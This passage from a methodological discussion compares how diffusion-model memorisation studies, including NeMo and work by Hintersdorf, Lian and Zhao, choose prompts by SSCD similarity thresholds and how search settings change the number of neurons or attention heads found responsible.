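Researchers can also use a threshold to choose which prompts to study. Hintersdorf, Lian, Zhao and their colleagues all drew on the same collection of 500 memorised prompts, which *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models* describes as having similarities above 0.7. Yet Lian and colleagues measured an average of 0.512 before any intervention. Zhao and colleagues found that many of the prompts scored low, and kept only those above 0.7. Their remaining template prompts for Stable Diffusion v1.4 averaged 0.776, while the median for templates in NeMo was 0.04. Zhao and colleagues argue that including weakly memorised prompts makes methods for preventing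 copying look better than they are. But their filter removes the template copies that SSCD fails to recognise, which makes SSCD look more suitable for templates than it is.

The number of components identified as responsible depends more on the search procedure than on an SSCD threshold. NeMo stops its search at a set SSIM value, and lowering that value increases the number of neurons only slightly. Skipping the last step, which switches neurons back on to test whether they matter, raises the median number of neurons from 4 to 26.5 for verbatim copies and from 21 to 674.5 for templates. In the attention-head study, the number of heads per layer is a setting. Treating two, three or four heads in each of the first four layers gave SSCD values of 0.169, 0.158 and 0.153, so the experiment gives little reason to prefer one number over another.
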